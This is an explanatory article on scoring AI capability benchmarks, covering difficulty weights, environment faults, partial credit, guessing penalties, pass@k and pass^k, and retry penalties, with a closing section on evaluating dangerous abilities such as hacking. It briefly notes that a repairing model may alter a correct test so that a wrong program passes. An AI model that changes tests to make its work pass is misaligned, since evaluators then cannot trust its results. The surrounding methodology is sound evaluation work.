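Giving every task the same weight does not avoid the choice either, because the number of tasks at each level then acts as the weight. If X and Y kept their success rates on 10 easy and 15 hard tasks, they would tie at 12, and with more hard tasks Y would lead. Sun and colleagues measured how far the questions in 25 benchmarks would have to move, on average, to be spread evenly from easiest to hardest. The distance was at least a tenth of the whole scale in 10 of the benchmarks. The search determines the mix of difficulties in an adaptive evaluation, so a plain average over its tasks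 gives each difficulty level a weight that nobody chose.

### When the tested models set the difficulty

Difficulty estimates become circular when they come from the same results they help to score. Hua and colleagues used the scores of 14 models to select the 400 hardest items in each of 13 subtasks, then reported how 14 models, apparently the same ones, did on this subset. The best overall score fell from 51.1 to 31.9. Some of this drop comes from the selection itself, because items these models happened to do badly on were more likely to be selected.

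An extreme example shows roughly how large the effect can be. Suppose 14 models guess at random on equally difficult four-option questions. Their average score is 25%. If an evaluator picks the 20% of questions with the fewest correct guesses and scores the same answers again, the average falls to about 10%. If the models answered those questions again, the average would return to 25%, so repeating the test is a simple way to detect the effect.

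A large, mixed pool reduces the influence of any one model. When Zhang and colleagues removed one of their 30 models, the new difficulty ranking correlated with the old one at 0.998. With 15 models removed, the correlation was still 0.94. However, a large, mixed pool does not correct errors that most of its models share.

Separate models can also set the difficulty. *XDomainBench* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for scientific reasoning across disciplines, combines the results of three fixed pilot models with measures of text complexity. The estimate is independent of the tested models' results as long as none of the pilots is also being tested. But it is coarse, because three models with one trial each can produce only four solve counts, from zero to three.

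PrismBench has a different kind of circularity. GPT-4o-mini designs the tasks and is also one of the eight tested models, so it solves problems that reflect how it interprets each difficulty level. This might help it if it writes the kinds of problems it can solve, but the published results don't show whether it does. Its success rates were close to GPT-4o's on very easy tasks and lower at every other level. Testing it on another designer's tasks would show whether it benefits from solving its own.

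### Weights that express importance

An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by using the weights to express how much success at each difficulty level matters. For example, a company that wants a model for difficult repairs may decide that one hard success matters as much as four easy ones. No measurement can prove this decision wrong, and a model's results don't change it.

Weights need not rise with difficulty. *MoodBench 1.0* (Jing, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for emotional companionship systems, gives low-difficulty tasks 30% of an ability's score, medium ones 55% and high ones 15%. With such weights, a model that does well in ordinary conversations scores higher than one that does well only in unusual ones. The weights apply to the average score at each level, so adding tasks at one level doesn't increase its influence. For abilities with no medium tasks, the split is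 60% low and 40% high, which raises the high level's weight from half the low level's to two thirds of it.

Sun and colleagues describe the same idea as a target distribution, which sets how much each part of the difficulty scale should count and can reflect the intended use. They recommend an even distribution when an evaluator doesn't know where two models differ. Any other distribution can understate the true average difference between the models if they differ where the weights are low.

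Justifying the weights by importance has limits. The evaluator has to set the weights before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could choose the ratio that puts a favoured model first. The levels still need accurate labels, since a high weight for hard tasks has little meaning if those tasks are no harder than the medium ones. A weighted score describes how useful a model is for a stated purpose, so a higher score does not by itself mean greater ability. Importance is also an incomplete guide for the search, because an important cell may already have a well-established success rate.

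## Penalizing failed runs and execution errors

Difficulty weights affect only solved tasks. A failed run earns a negative reward at every difficulty level, and the search uses that reward as evidence about the tested model. But runs also fail because a server stopped responding or a task made no sense. Penalizing these runs makes the cell look harder for the model than it is.

### What a failure is evidence of

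The table sorts the common causes of failure by what an evaluator can learn from them.

| What went wrong | What it is evidence about | What to do with the run |
|---|---|---|
| The program gave a wrong result | The tested ability | Score it as a failure |
| The model's code crashed | The tested ability, if the model knew what the environment provides | Score it as a failure and record the cause |
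| The test environment broke down | The evaluator's equipment | Repair the environment and rerun the task |
| The task was invalid | The task designer | Exclude the run and write a new task |
| A test was wrong | Whoever wrote the test | Correct the test and regrade the same solution |
| The model refused the task | Willingness, not ability | Report it separately |

Majdinasab and colleagues call a task invalid if it misses the intended concept, such as a sorting problem labeled dynamic programming, or if its requirements are ambiguous or contradictory. As with wrong difficulty labels, they rely on the search to return to nodes with surprising results and try a new task. This may catch a contradictory task that an otherwise strong model fails, but not a mislabeled sorting problem that the model solves as expected. That success then counts as evidence about dynamic programming.

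Checking the tasks beforehand could catch both. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) describe an AI system that inspects benchmark tasks one by one for hidden dependencies on the environment, incomplete instructions and overly narrow grading rules. They think human reviewers cannot reliably find these problems.

How to treat a refusal depends on the purpose of the evaluation. An evaluator who wants to know what a model could do should not count a refusal as inability, while a company choosing a model for daily work may reasonably count it as a failure. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that AI agents carry out in a computer terminal, removed two tasks from version 4.0 because of refusals, which makes the scores easier to interpret but reduces the benchmark's coverage.

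In the leaderboard runs for version 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and sometimes exceeded its output limit. The maintainers had not enabled a higher limit that might have helped. These failures reflect both the model's verbosity and the evaluator's settings, so the report should list the output limit next to the score.

Environment faults do count as evidence about the model when the evaluation is meant to test how it handles them. *OccuBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks in simulated environments, injects such faults. When tools returned incomplete data without an error message, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 53.9% of the tasks, down from 71.5%. Explicit errors such as timeouts reduced completion less, since they prompt an agent to try again. *Claw-Eval* (2026) measures recovery from randomly injected server errors and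 delays with a robustness score that is separate from ordinary task completion.

Rerunning failed tasks can bias the result. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each task in a cell, and the evaluator suspects an environment fault after every failure and reruns the task once. The measured success rate rises to 75%, even if the environment worked correctly. The evaluator should decide on reruns from evidence that doesn't depend on the verdict, such as a log showing that the sandbox never started, and should apply the same rule to successful runs.

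Terminal-Bench's version numbers distinguish corrections by what they require. A change to a task or to the agent's resources requires new runs, a change to the grading requires only regrading, and a change to the documentation requires neither. An adaptive evaluation needs a stricter rule, because by the time a run is regraded, the search has already used the wrong reward to choose later cells. It is better to withhold the reward until the run has passed a check for faults.

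### How far faults move scores

Several recent audits suggest that such faults are common. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures, in which agents operated websites and desktop software. Two language models labeled every run, and two groups of people labeled 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed.

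An audit of runs recorded as failures found that the verdict was wrong in 15.3% of them (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected the result. One agent, for example, correctly listed five book recommendations and was still marked as failing. In another 4.7%, the task was broken, as when an agent had to report a computer's battery level on a virtual machine that had no battery data. Across benchmarks, the error rate ranged from 0 of 24 runs on WorkArena to 5 of 23 on WebArena. Because the audit covered only recorded failures, it gives no estimate of how often checkers accept bad work.

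Faults cause a larger share of failures as models improve. If 5% of tasks are impossible, they account for about one in ten failures for a model that fails half of the valid tasks, and about one in three for a model that fails a tenth of them. A search for failures in a strong model will therefore find many that the model did not cause, and it will keep finding them if the task designer tends to write impossible tasks for the same cells.

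Faults can also change the sign of the expected reward. With the illustrative values, a model that solves 80% of the tasks in a very easy cell has an expected reward of 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2. If faults make one run in five fail, whatever the model does, its success rate drops to 64% and its expected reward to 3.2 − 3.6 = −0.4.

Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists three kinds of defect: outside software that had changed since the benchmark's release, resource limits too tight for valid solutions, and instructions that didn't match the tests. Buchanan and colleagues compared 19 agents on the old and corrected versions. Scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the ranking hardly changed (the two orders had a correlation of 0.958).

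That stability is reassuring for a ranking but not for a capability map, which needs the right level in each cell. It also doesn't necessarily hold in an adaptive evaluation, where models are given different tasks and so may get different numbers of broken ones. According to the release notes of Terminal-Bench (2026), every task had been solved after the corrections, including several that no agent had solved before. Before the corrections, a difficulty weight based on failure rates would have given those tasks the highest value in the benchmark.

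Computing resources can affect scores, as faulty tasks can. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the gap between the best- and worst-resourced setups on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was 6 percentage points. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a summary of the same experiments, adds that providing up to three times the specified resources mainly prevented spurious failures, while larger allocations helped agents solve problems they could not solve before. This matters for scoring because a program may run out of memory due to either the environment or a wasteful solution.

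For comparison, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that scores from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen. The resource effect is about as large as the top of that range. Averaging over more runs reduces chance variation but doesn't remove the resource effect, because a tight memory limit lowers scores in every run.

Buchanan and colleagues report a larger effect from the software that connects a model to its task. Switching this software while keeping the same OpenAI model lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget for each task closed the gap, so the failures came from the time limit rather than a lack of ability.

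### Missing libraries and faulty tests in PrismBench

Findings from PrismBench show how hard it can be to assign a failure to one row of the table. GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, often failed on its first attempt because its program used third-party libraries such as numpy. The sandbox had only base Python, so these programs crashed whether or not their logic was correct. Once the error message showed that a library was missing, the model usually wrote a correct solution without it.

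Whether this crash is the model's fault depends on its instructions. Majdinasab and colleagues wanted to test coding rather than knowledge of libraries, and they write that the task instructions prohibit such shortcuts. Neither the instructions to the task designer nor the sample task in their article mentions libraries, although the solver's own instructions may. The crash is a failure to follow instructions if the model was told not to use libraries, and otherwise only a wrong guess about what was installed.

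The scoring also treats similar shortcuts very differently. A program that imports numpy crashes, while one that calls Python's built-in sorting function on a task meant to test sorting can pass every test and earn the full reward. Majdinasab and colleagues attribute most of the successes of GPT-OSS-20b and DeepSeek-V3 to built-in functions and standard libraries, which they also regard as prohibited. An evaluator who wants to enforce such a ban has to check the code for violations. Dong and colleagues recommend that a checker accept every solution the task statement allows and reject any that breaks a stated constraint.

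These crashes may also have influenced the search. It often returned to nodes that combined sorting with functions, loops or recursion, even though GPT-OSS-20b eventually solved between 74% and 96% of the tasks there. Setup errors were common at these nodes. The simplest remedy is to list the available libraries in the task. Importing an unlisted library then counts fairly as the model's failure, and the evaluator doesn't use up queries on wrong assumptions about the sandbox.

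Some of GPT-4o's own tests also had wrong expected results, which made some correct solutions fail. These mistakes occurred mostly in tests that compared numbers or text. They are evidence only about the model's ability to write tests.

Majdinasab and colleagues found these faults with the help of Llama 3.1 405B, which reviewed GPT-4o's tests after the runs. The reward doesn't use this review, so the model still loses points on tests the review found faulty. The review's counts of faulty tests also don't show how many correct solutions failed because of them.

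A run can also count as a success when the program is wrong. If a model misunderstands a task in the same way when writing the program and its tests, the wrong program can pass the wrong tests. GPT-4o's programs and tests often had the same weakness, such as mishandling positions in a list.

With a reference solution and a set of reference tests, an evaluator could measure a model's ability to write programs separately from its ability to write tests. The evaluator runs the model's program against the reference tests and the model's tests against the reference solution. If the program passes but the reference solution fails the model's tests, the model can code but its tests are wrong. These checks require a verified solution for each task but no further queries to the model. An existing problem bank may supply that solution, but a task designer that writes new problems during the run does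 not.

### Partial credit

Even with a valid test suite, the designer must choose how to combine the test results. PrismBench uses all-or-nothing scoring, which gives the success reward only if every test passes. A program that fails one test in twenty earns only 1.9 points more than one that fails them all.

With full *partial credit*, a program would earn the same fraction of the success reward as the fraction of tests it passes. In the illustrative scheme, passing 19 of 20 tests on a medium task worth 15 points would earn 14.25. This gives the search more information in hard cells, where a model may never pass every test. Five failed runs in which programs passed nearly every test suggest a different next step from five in which they passed none.

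But the share of tests a program passes can overstate its ability. If the task is to tell even numbers from odd ones, a program that always answers "Even" passes half of a balanced set of tests without checking the number. Half credit on a very hard task would be worth 12.5 points, more than a perfect solution to an easy one.

Many easy tests can also hide one decisive failure. Suppose a program transfers money between accounts. Nineteen tests use ordinary amounts, and one checks that nobody can withdraw more than the account holds. A program that fails only the overdraft test scores 95%, but no bank could use it. With ten overdraft tests and ten ordinary ones, the same program might score 50%. The score therefore depends on how many tests the author writes for each requirement. In PrismBench, the tested model writes the tests, so a model that writes many easy ones would get more partial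 credit.

Crashes distort the share in the other direction. A misspelled name on the first line makes every test end in an error, while a serious logic flaw may affect only one. The number of failed tests reflects how much of the test suite a mistake affects, so it is a poor guide to how serious the mistake is or how long it would take to fix.

An evaluator can reduce these problems by grouping tests by requirement and giving credit for each requirement met. It can also give no credit to a solution that fails an essential requirement, such as the overdraft check. All-or-nothing scoring is still better for the reported success rate when users need a complete solution, but partial credit can guide the search.

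Whichever rule the evaluator chooses, twenty tests of one program are a single trial of the model, because they test the same code and often fail together. A capability map that counted them as twenty independent trials would show far too little uncertainty.

### Crashes and wrong results

PrismBench subtracts up to 3 points for crashes and up to 2 for wrong results. Majdinasab and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it may be because a program that crashes is useless as it stands, while one that gives some wrong results could still be right in most cases.

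That reasoning suits a search for working programs. *Optimizing Prompt Sequences using Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Based Optimization* (Yu, Bastian and colleagues, 2025) uses tree search to find plans from which a language model can write programs for mathematical optimization problems. A program that crashes or runs out of time gets a reward of −1, while any program that runs gets between 0 and 10, depending on how complete and correct its output is. A crash scores lowest because it leaves the evaluator no solution to grade. The paper also reports the share of programs that run as a separate figure from the reward.

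The argument for penalizing a wrong result more than a crash is that a crash is easier to notice. For example, if a program that calculates medicine doses stops with an error because a patient's weight is missing, a nurse can look the weight up. If the program silently assumes a weight and prints a dose, the patient might get the wrong amount. Stopping with an error can even be the correct behavior, as in some tasks on error handling.

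A crash is often easier to repair as well, because the error message points to the problem. *CrypFormBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a benchmark on cryptographic schemes, the procedures that keep digital communication secure. The tested models write and repair formal descriptions of these schemes, which verification software then checks. In the repair task, fixing descriptions that don't compile counts for 0.4 of the score, and fixing those that compile but lead to a false result counts for 0.6, because Li and colleagues consider errors of meaning harder to repair.

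Their results support this view. Using the compiler's messages, the best coding models repaired about 60% of the broken descriptions enough for the software to analyze them. They did worse when the description already compiled and they had to find errors in its meaning.

The weights of 0.4 and 0.6, however, give credit for repairs, while PrismBench's weights subtract points for mistakes. A harder repair deserves more credit, but its difficulty alone doesn't justify a larger deduction for the mistake. The evaluator needs a further reason, such as the harm that an unnoticed wrong result can do.

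The same benchmark heavily penalizes output that doesn't run when it scores the writing of new descriptions. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of descriptions the software can analyze and the correctness rate among those descriptions. A harmonic mean stays low if either rate is low. Only 5% of GPT-4o's descriptions could be analyzed, and all of those were correct, which gives 2 × 0.05 × 1 / 1.05, or about 9.5 out of 100. A plain average would have given 52.5.

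In PrismBench, weighting crashes and wrong results differently changes the reward for a complete failure by only one point. An evaluator with no specific reason to rank one as worse could weight them equally and record them separately. Separate records are more useful for the capability map than the one-point difference because they show whether the model struggles with the programming language or with the problem.

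### Penalties meant to change behavior

Test makers also use penalties to discourage guessing. In a multiple-choice test with k options, the traditional *correction for guessing* gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a blank and −1/(k − 1) for a wrong answer. With four options, a wrong answer costs a third of a point. A blind guess is right once in k tries, so its expected score is

1/k − ((k − 1)/k) · 1/(k − 1) = 1/k − 1/k = 0

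Blind guessing therefore gains nothing on average, but guessing still helps anyone who can rule out an option. With three of the four options left, the expected score is 1/3 − (2/3)(1/3) = 1/9.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues propose a more general rule. The instructions state a confidence target t, and the model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model is right with probability p, answering has an expected score of

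p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is zero when p equals t and positive when p is higher. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model with a 70% chance of being right should expect to lose 0.2 points by answering, and one with an 80% chance should expect to gain 0.2. The correction for guessing is the special case in which t is 1/k, the success rate of a blind guess.

Such a rule can change a model's behavior only if the model is given the rule. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the target stated in the prompt. This also avoids a dispute over the right penalty, since for any target the best behavior is to answer when the chance of being right is above that target.

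A penalty that the model doesn't know about can change its score but not its answers. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, getting 10 right and 30 wrong. Its raw score is 70. Subtracting a third of a point for each wrong answer gives 70 − 30/3 = 60, which is a better estimate of what it knows. This correction can change how models rank only if some of them leave questions blank. If every model answers every question, R right answers become (4R − 100)/3 points, which always rises with R.

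Telling the model about the penalty may not be enough to change its behavior. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that earlier training methods, which reward right answers and penalize wrong ones at a fixed rate, teach a model one attitude to risk that it cannot adapt to a user's needs. An earlier method that put a confidence target in the prompt failed to produce different behavior for different targets. An evaluator can test for this by asking the same questions with targets of 0.5 and 0.9. If the model declines to answer equally often at both targets, the penalty isn't influencing its choices.

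PrismBench's penalties change only the measurement. The tested model sees the output of its tests but not its reward, and it cannot decline a task. Increasing the penalty for crashes therefore cannot make the model more careful to avoid them.

If an evaluator revealed the mapping reward and let the model decline for 0 points, the confidence target would equal the break-even rate. With the illustrative values, that rate is 67% for a very easy task and 29% for a very hard one. The model would therefore have reason to attempt hard tasks at lower confidence than easy ones, which few evaluators would want.

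Letting a model decline also leaves gaps in the capability map, because a declined task gives no direct evidence of whether the model could have solved it. A cautious model and a weak one might decline the same tasks. To measure ability and judgment separately, an evaluator can ask the model to state its confidence, then require an attempt whatever it says.

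## Charging for repeated attempts and outside help

PrismBench lets a model retry a failed task but penalizes each retry. Whether the penalty makes sense depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A model that solves a task on its fourth attempt can do the task, but it may be too unreliable for a user who needs a right answer the first time, or too expensive for one who pays for every attempt. Evaluators therefore need to measure ability, reliability and cost separately.

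### One success in k tries, or k in a row

The usual measure of what a model can do with retries is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k independent tries succeeds. If each try succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 20% chance per try reaches 89% at k = 10. Reliability needs a different measure, *pass^k* (pronounced "pass hat k"), the chance that all k tries succeed:

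pass^k = p^k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. The two are equal at k = 1. As k grows, pass@k rises towards 100% and pass^k falls towards zero, unless the success rate p on each attempt is 0 or 1. For example, a model that succeeds 90% of the time gets eight successes in a row only 43% of the time.

*τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for a benchmark in which AI agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, but its rate of succeeding eight times out of eight was 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, the eight-out-of-eight rate would be only 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have been dependable on some tasks and weak on others, a difference of the kind a capability map should show.

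Newer models also show a large gap between solving a task at least once in 20 tries (pass@20) and solving it every time (pass^20). *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave each model 20 tries at each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.89%, but its pass^20 was 17.60%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on single tries and second on pass^20, so the choice of measure changes the ranking as well as the scores.

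A high pass@k helps a user only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, measured how much this matters with Codex-S, an early model for writing programs. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one program each. With 100 programs per problem, using the problem's tests to pick out a correct one raised this to 77.5%, while choosing the program with the highest average log-probability per token raised it to only 44.5%.

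### Estimating both measures from a limited number of tries

An evaluator has to estimate p. The obvious estimate of pass@k, which puts the observed success rate into the formula, is too low on average. Suppose that p is 50% and the evaluator estimates pass@2 from two tries. The true value is 75%. The observed rate is 0, 50% or 100% with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the formula turns these rates into estimates of 0, 75% and 100%, so the average estimate is 62.5%.

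Chen and colleagues avoid this bias by making n tries, with n at least as large as k, and counting the successes c. Their estimate for one task is

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n tries, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. With 2 successes in 10 tries and k = 5, 252 choices are possible, and 56 contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%, whereas the obvious method gives 67%. Chen and colleagues used 200 tries per problem for values of k up to 100.

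The matching estimate for pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k). Here the plug-in estimate errs in the other direction and makes a model look too reliable. *One Success Isn't Reliability* uses a plug-in estimate for pass^20, which normally means raising the observed success rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 successes in 20 tries would then score 36%, although the unbiased estimate is zero. The paper's pass^20 figures may therefore be somewhat too high.

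The evaluator should calculate either measure for each task and then average the results, because sets of tasks with the same average success rate can respond very differently to retries. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) illustrates this with two invented sets of three tasks, one with success rates of 0.1%, 70% and 90% and the other with 5%, 10% and 25%. On a single try, the first set averages 53% and the second 13%. At k = 20, the second set leads by 84% to 67%, because 20 tries barely help with the 0.1% task.

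Both estimates require independent attempts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that earlier attempts must leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. For example, an agent that has cancelled a customer's order cannot repeat the attempt under the same conditions. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) also warns against using n for the number of test cases run on a single program.

### Attempts with feedback

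PrismBench's attempts are not independent, because the model sees what went wrong before it submits a repair. Majdinasab and colleagues call their measure *success@k*, the chance of solving the task within k attempts with feedback. If p₁ is the chance that the first attempt succeeds, and p₂ the chance that the second succeeds after the first has failed, and so on, then

success@k = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

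When a model gets feedback between attempts, its success rate within k attempts can be much higher than pass@k. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of succeeding on its first attempt because it usually relies on a missing library, and a 90% chance on its second attempt after seeing the error message. Its success rate within two attempts is 92%, compared with 36% for two independent attempts.

Feedback can also fail to help, or keep the model working on a wrong approach. If a model misunderstands a task and keeps repairing the same flawed program, its later attempts may have almost no chance of succeeding. With a 20% chance of success on the first attempt, four such attempts succeed about 20% of the time, while four fresh starts would succeed 59% of the time. A model's success@4 and pass@4 are therefore not comparable, and neither measures reliability.

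PrismBench's success rates include tasks solved through the fixer, so a success can follow as many as five programs. An evaluator who records the result of every attempt can use the same runs to report both first-attempt success and success within any number of attempts, whatever penalty the search uses.

### Flat fees, discounts and contest rules

With the illustrative values, three retries at a flat fee of 1 per retry remove 60% of the success reward for a very easy task, 30% for an easy one and 12% for a very hard one. A percentage discount would remove the same share at every difficulty level. The table compares four rules for a task that the model solves after three retries. The last column shows how much three retries subtract if the model never solves the task, ignoring the fixer and the test results.

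| Rule | Very easy, solved | Very hard, solved | Charge if unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| Flat fee of 1 per retry | 2 | 22 | 3 |
| Discount of 10% per retry | 3.5 | 17.5 | 0 |
| Flat fee of 1, solved tasks only | 2 | 22 | 0 |

Programming contests have long had to decide how to penalize repeated attempts. The 2026 World Finals rules of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) add 20 penalty minutes for each rejected program, but only on problems that the team eventually solves. Programs that don't compile incur no penalty. The rules rank teams by the number of problems solved and use time only to break ties, so penalties can never make a solved problem worth less than an unsolved one.

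The contest site Codeforces uses two systems. Some of its rounds follow the ICPC rule with a smaller penalty, which chillingjellyfish's announcement of *Educational Codeforces Round 189* (2026) sets at 10 minutes. In its standard rounds, each problem has a starting value x that falls during the contest. A 2024 tutorial by the user djm03178 gives the score for a problem solved in minute t of a contest lasting d minutes, after w wrong submissions, as

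score = max(0.3x, x − ⌊120xt / (250d)⌋ − 50w)

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. A contestant who solves a 500-point problem after 30 minutes of a two-hour contest, with two wrong submissions, loses 60 points for time and 100 for the mistakes, leaving a score of 340. A solved problem is always worth at least 30% of its starting value.

Another user, ag._., criticized the flat 50-point penalty because it takes 20% of a 250-point problem but 2% of a 2,500-point one, and proposed a 4% deduction instead. A commenter objected that hard problems usually need more submissions, so a mistake on one deserves a milder penalty. ag._. replied that a mistake on an easy problem often comes from misreading it, and that an easy problem may be the only one a beginner solves.

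Both arguments also apply to capability evaluations. A percentage discount is better for judging how well the model solved a task, because it treats the levels alike and cannot turn a success into a loss as long as the discounts total less than 100%. If the charge represents the price of another query, a flat fee is better, because that price doesn't depend on how many points the task is worth.

In PrismBench's mapping reward, a complete failure without crashes currently earns −10, including an 8-point penalty for effort. If the reward penalized effort only on solved tasks, the same failure would earn −2, and the break-even success rate would fall from 67% to 29% at the very easy level and from 29% to 7% at the very hard level.

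The rule would also need a minimum score for solved tasks, because a very easy task solved through the fixer would otherwise earn −3, one point less than a task the model never solved. Using Codeforces's 30% floor would raise that score to 1.5.

The contests also exempt some mistakes. On Codeforces, a program that fails the very first test doesn't count as a wrong submission, according to the default rules posted by MikeMirzayanov. A program that crashed immediately because of a missing library would therefore go unpenalized there, but in PrismBench it uses up an attempt. Contests can also cap attempts instead of penalizing them. The *Contest Rules* of IOI 2025, the international informatics olympiad for school students, allow 50 submissions per task. PrismBench combines a much lower cap with its penalties.

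### What a success costs

Counting attempts is a poor way to measure resource use, because one attempt can take far more computation than another. In the Terminal-Bench leaderboard runs described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5 used more than three times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) as Claude Opus 5. A leaderboard that reports token use or monetary cost beside accuracy shows this difference, which a penalty per attempt misses.

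The most useful single figure is usually the cost per success. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* defines it as the total cost divided by the number of successes, and counts failed attempts, recovery and human review in the total. In an invented example, model A costs $1 per try and succeeds 20% of the time, while model B costs $3 per try and succeeds 90% of the time. Model A therefore costs $5 per success and model B costs $3.33. If a person also spends $2 worth of time checking each try, the costs per success rise to $15 and $5.56.

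PrismBench's penalties aren't proportional to the compute used. A solution that passes on the first attempt takes three queries, and a failed run takes seven. The fixer accounts for one of the four extra queries but 5 of the 8 penalty points. Its prompt is longer than a repair prompt because it includes the whole history of the task, but the penalty would be proportional only if a fixer query used five times as much compute as a repair query.

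The published costs of whole runs are also hard to use for comparing models. A run on Llama 3.1 8B took 183 queries and cost $8, or 4.4 cents per query. A run on the 405B version, which is about fifty times larger, took 1,094 queries and cost $24, or 2.2 cents per query. The smaller model probably cost more per query because the totals include GPT-4o's fees for analysing results in the third phase, where most of the 8B model's nodes were. The 8B model's run was cheap because the search ended early, not because the model solved tasks cheaply. An evaluator who reports cost should list the tested model's fees separately from those of the task designer and the analysts.

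Money, tokens and time also measure somewhat different things. Prices change and differ between providers, so a cost in dollars needs a date and is best reported with the token counts. Running time can depend more on the provider than on the model. The DeepSeek-V3 run was the longest of the eight, at 77 minutes, which Majdinasab and colleagues attribute to slow responses and rate limits.

Reporting the number of attempts and the amount of outside help beside the success rate is usually better than subtracting a penalty for them inside the reward. With the penalty included, a low score in a cell could mean that the model failed there or that it succeeded only with many attempts or a lot of help. The cost of another run may still need to factor into whether the search continues, but that is a decision about the evaluator's budget.

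### PrismBench's fixer figures

PrismBench charges for calls to the fixer because it treats them as outside help. Majdinasab and colleagues report how often each model needed the fixer, which they call the average intervention rate. The table gives this rate for three models, along with the success rates of GPT-OSS-20b.

| Level | GPT-OSS-20b, success | GPT-OSS-20b, fixer | GPT-4o, fixer | DeepSeek-V3, fixer |
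|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 89% | 1.33 | 4.67 | 3.33 |
| Easy | 85% | 3.33 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Medium | 75% | 4.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Hard | 60% | 2.67 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| Very hard | 49% | 9.67 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

GPT-OSS-20b had the highest fixer figure of the eight models at every level except very easy. Its highest value, 9.67, was for very hard tasks, where it also had the best success rate, ahead of the next best at 29%. Majdinasab and colleagues conclude that its first attempts often fail but that it is the best of the eight at repairing programs. If they are right, the fixer penalty takes points from GPT-OSS-20b for its skill at repair.

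The published intervention rates don't fit the article's own definition. The article defines the rate as the share of nodes at which the model used the fixer, so it could not exceed 1, yet most of the published values do. They can't be plain counts of fixer use either. DeepSeek-V3's figure for very hard tasks is zero, although it failed 72% of them and every failed run goes through the fixer.

The figures may count only the tasks that the fixer repaired. PrismBench's logs record whether the fixer fixed the task, which would produce such a count. GPT-OSS-20b had about 118 very hard nodes and failed roughly 60 of them, so it must have used the fixer far more than 9.67 times, but 9.67 is a plausible number of successful repairs.

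If that reading is right and each node counts as one run, the fixer rescued about 10 of the 70 very hard tasks that reached it, compared with 2 of 64 for GPT-4o. This would support the view that GPT-OSS-20b is better at last-step repairs, but would also mean that most of its very hard successes came without the fixer. The released code or logs could confirm the explanation. Majdinasab and colleagues define a more suitable measure, the share of fixer uses that end in success, but they report the intervention figures instead in their tables by difficulty and concept.

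A successful repair at this step is weaker evidence than an ordinary success because the fixer can also change the tests, and it may alter a correct test so that a wrong program passes. An evaluator could check for this by running the repaired program against separate tests.

The term "outside help" doesn't quite fit the published experiments, because each model was its own fixer. The fixer step was in effect a fifth attempt with more information. A penalty is easier to justify when another model does the repair, but a penalty of 5 is then too lenient for a measure of ability, since the tested model did not solve the task. It would be clearer to record whether the tested model succeeded alone, after error messages, with full information, or through another model.

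### When a charge for retries makes sense

Evaluations of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, should seldom deduct points for retries. A determined user can try again and, for many attacks, can easily see whether a try has worked. A model that succeeds 2% of the time looks harmless on a single try, but it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50. If each extra attempt lost 1 point, a very hard task that the model solved on the thirtieth attempt would score 25 − 29 = −4, and the search would tend to leave the cell where testing was most needed.

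Retries also matter for showing that a dangerous ability is absent. Twenty failures in twenty independent tries are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 14% per try. At that rate, a user with ten tries would succeed 78% of the time. An evaluator can also miss an ability because of the model's settings. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best on single tries at a sampling temperature of 0.2, but did best with 100 tries at 0.8, which makes answers more varied. An evaluator who tests only at the best setting for single tries may underestimate what a persistent user could achieve.

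The same reasoning applies to help from other models or from people, because a determined user can obtain such help as well. The evaluator should record the help but not subtract points for it. Some attacks limit retries, for instance when a failed attempt alerts the defenders or uses up scarce materials. In those cases, reporting pass@k for the number of tries an attacker could realistically make is more informative than choosing an arbitrary penalty.

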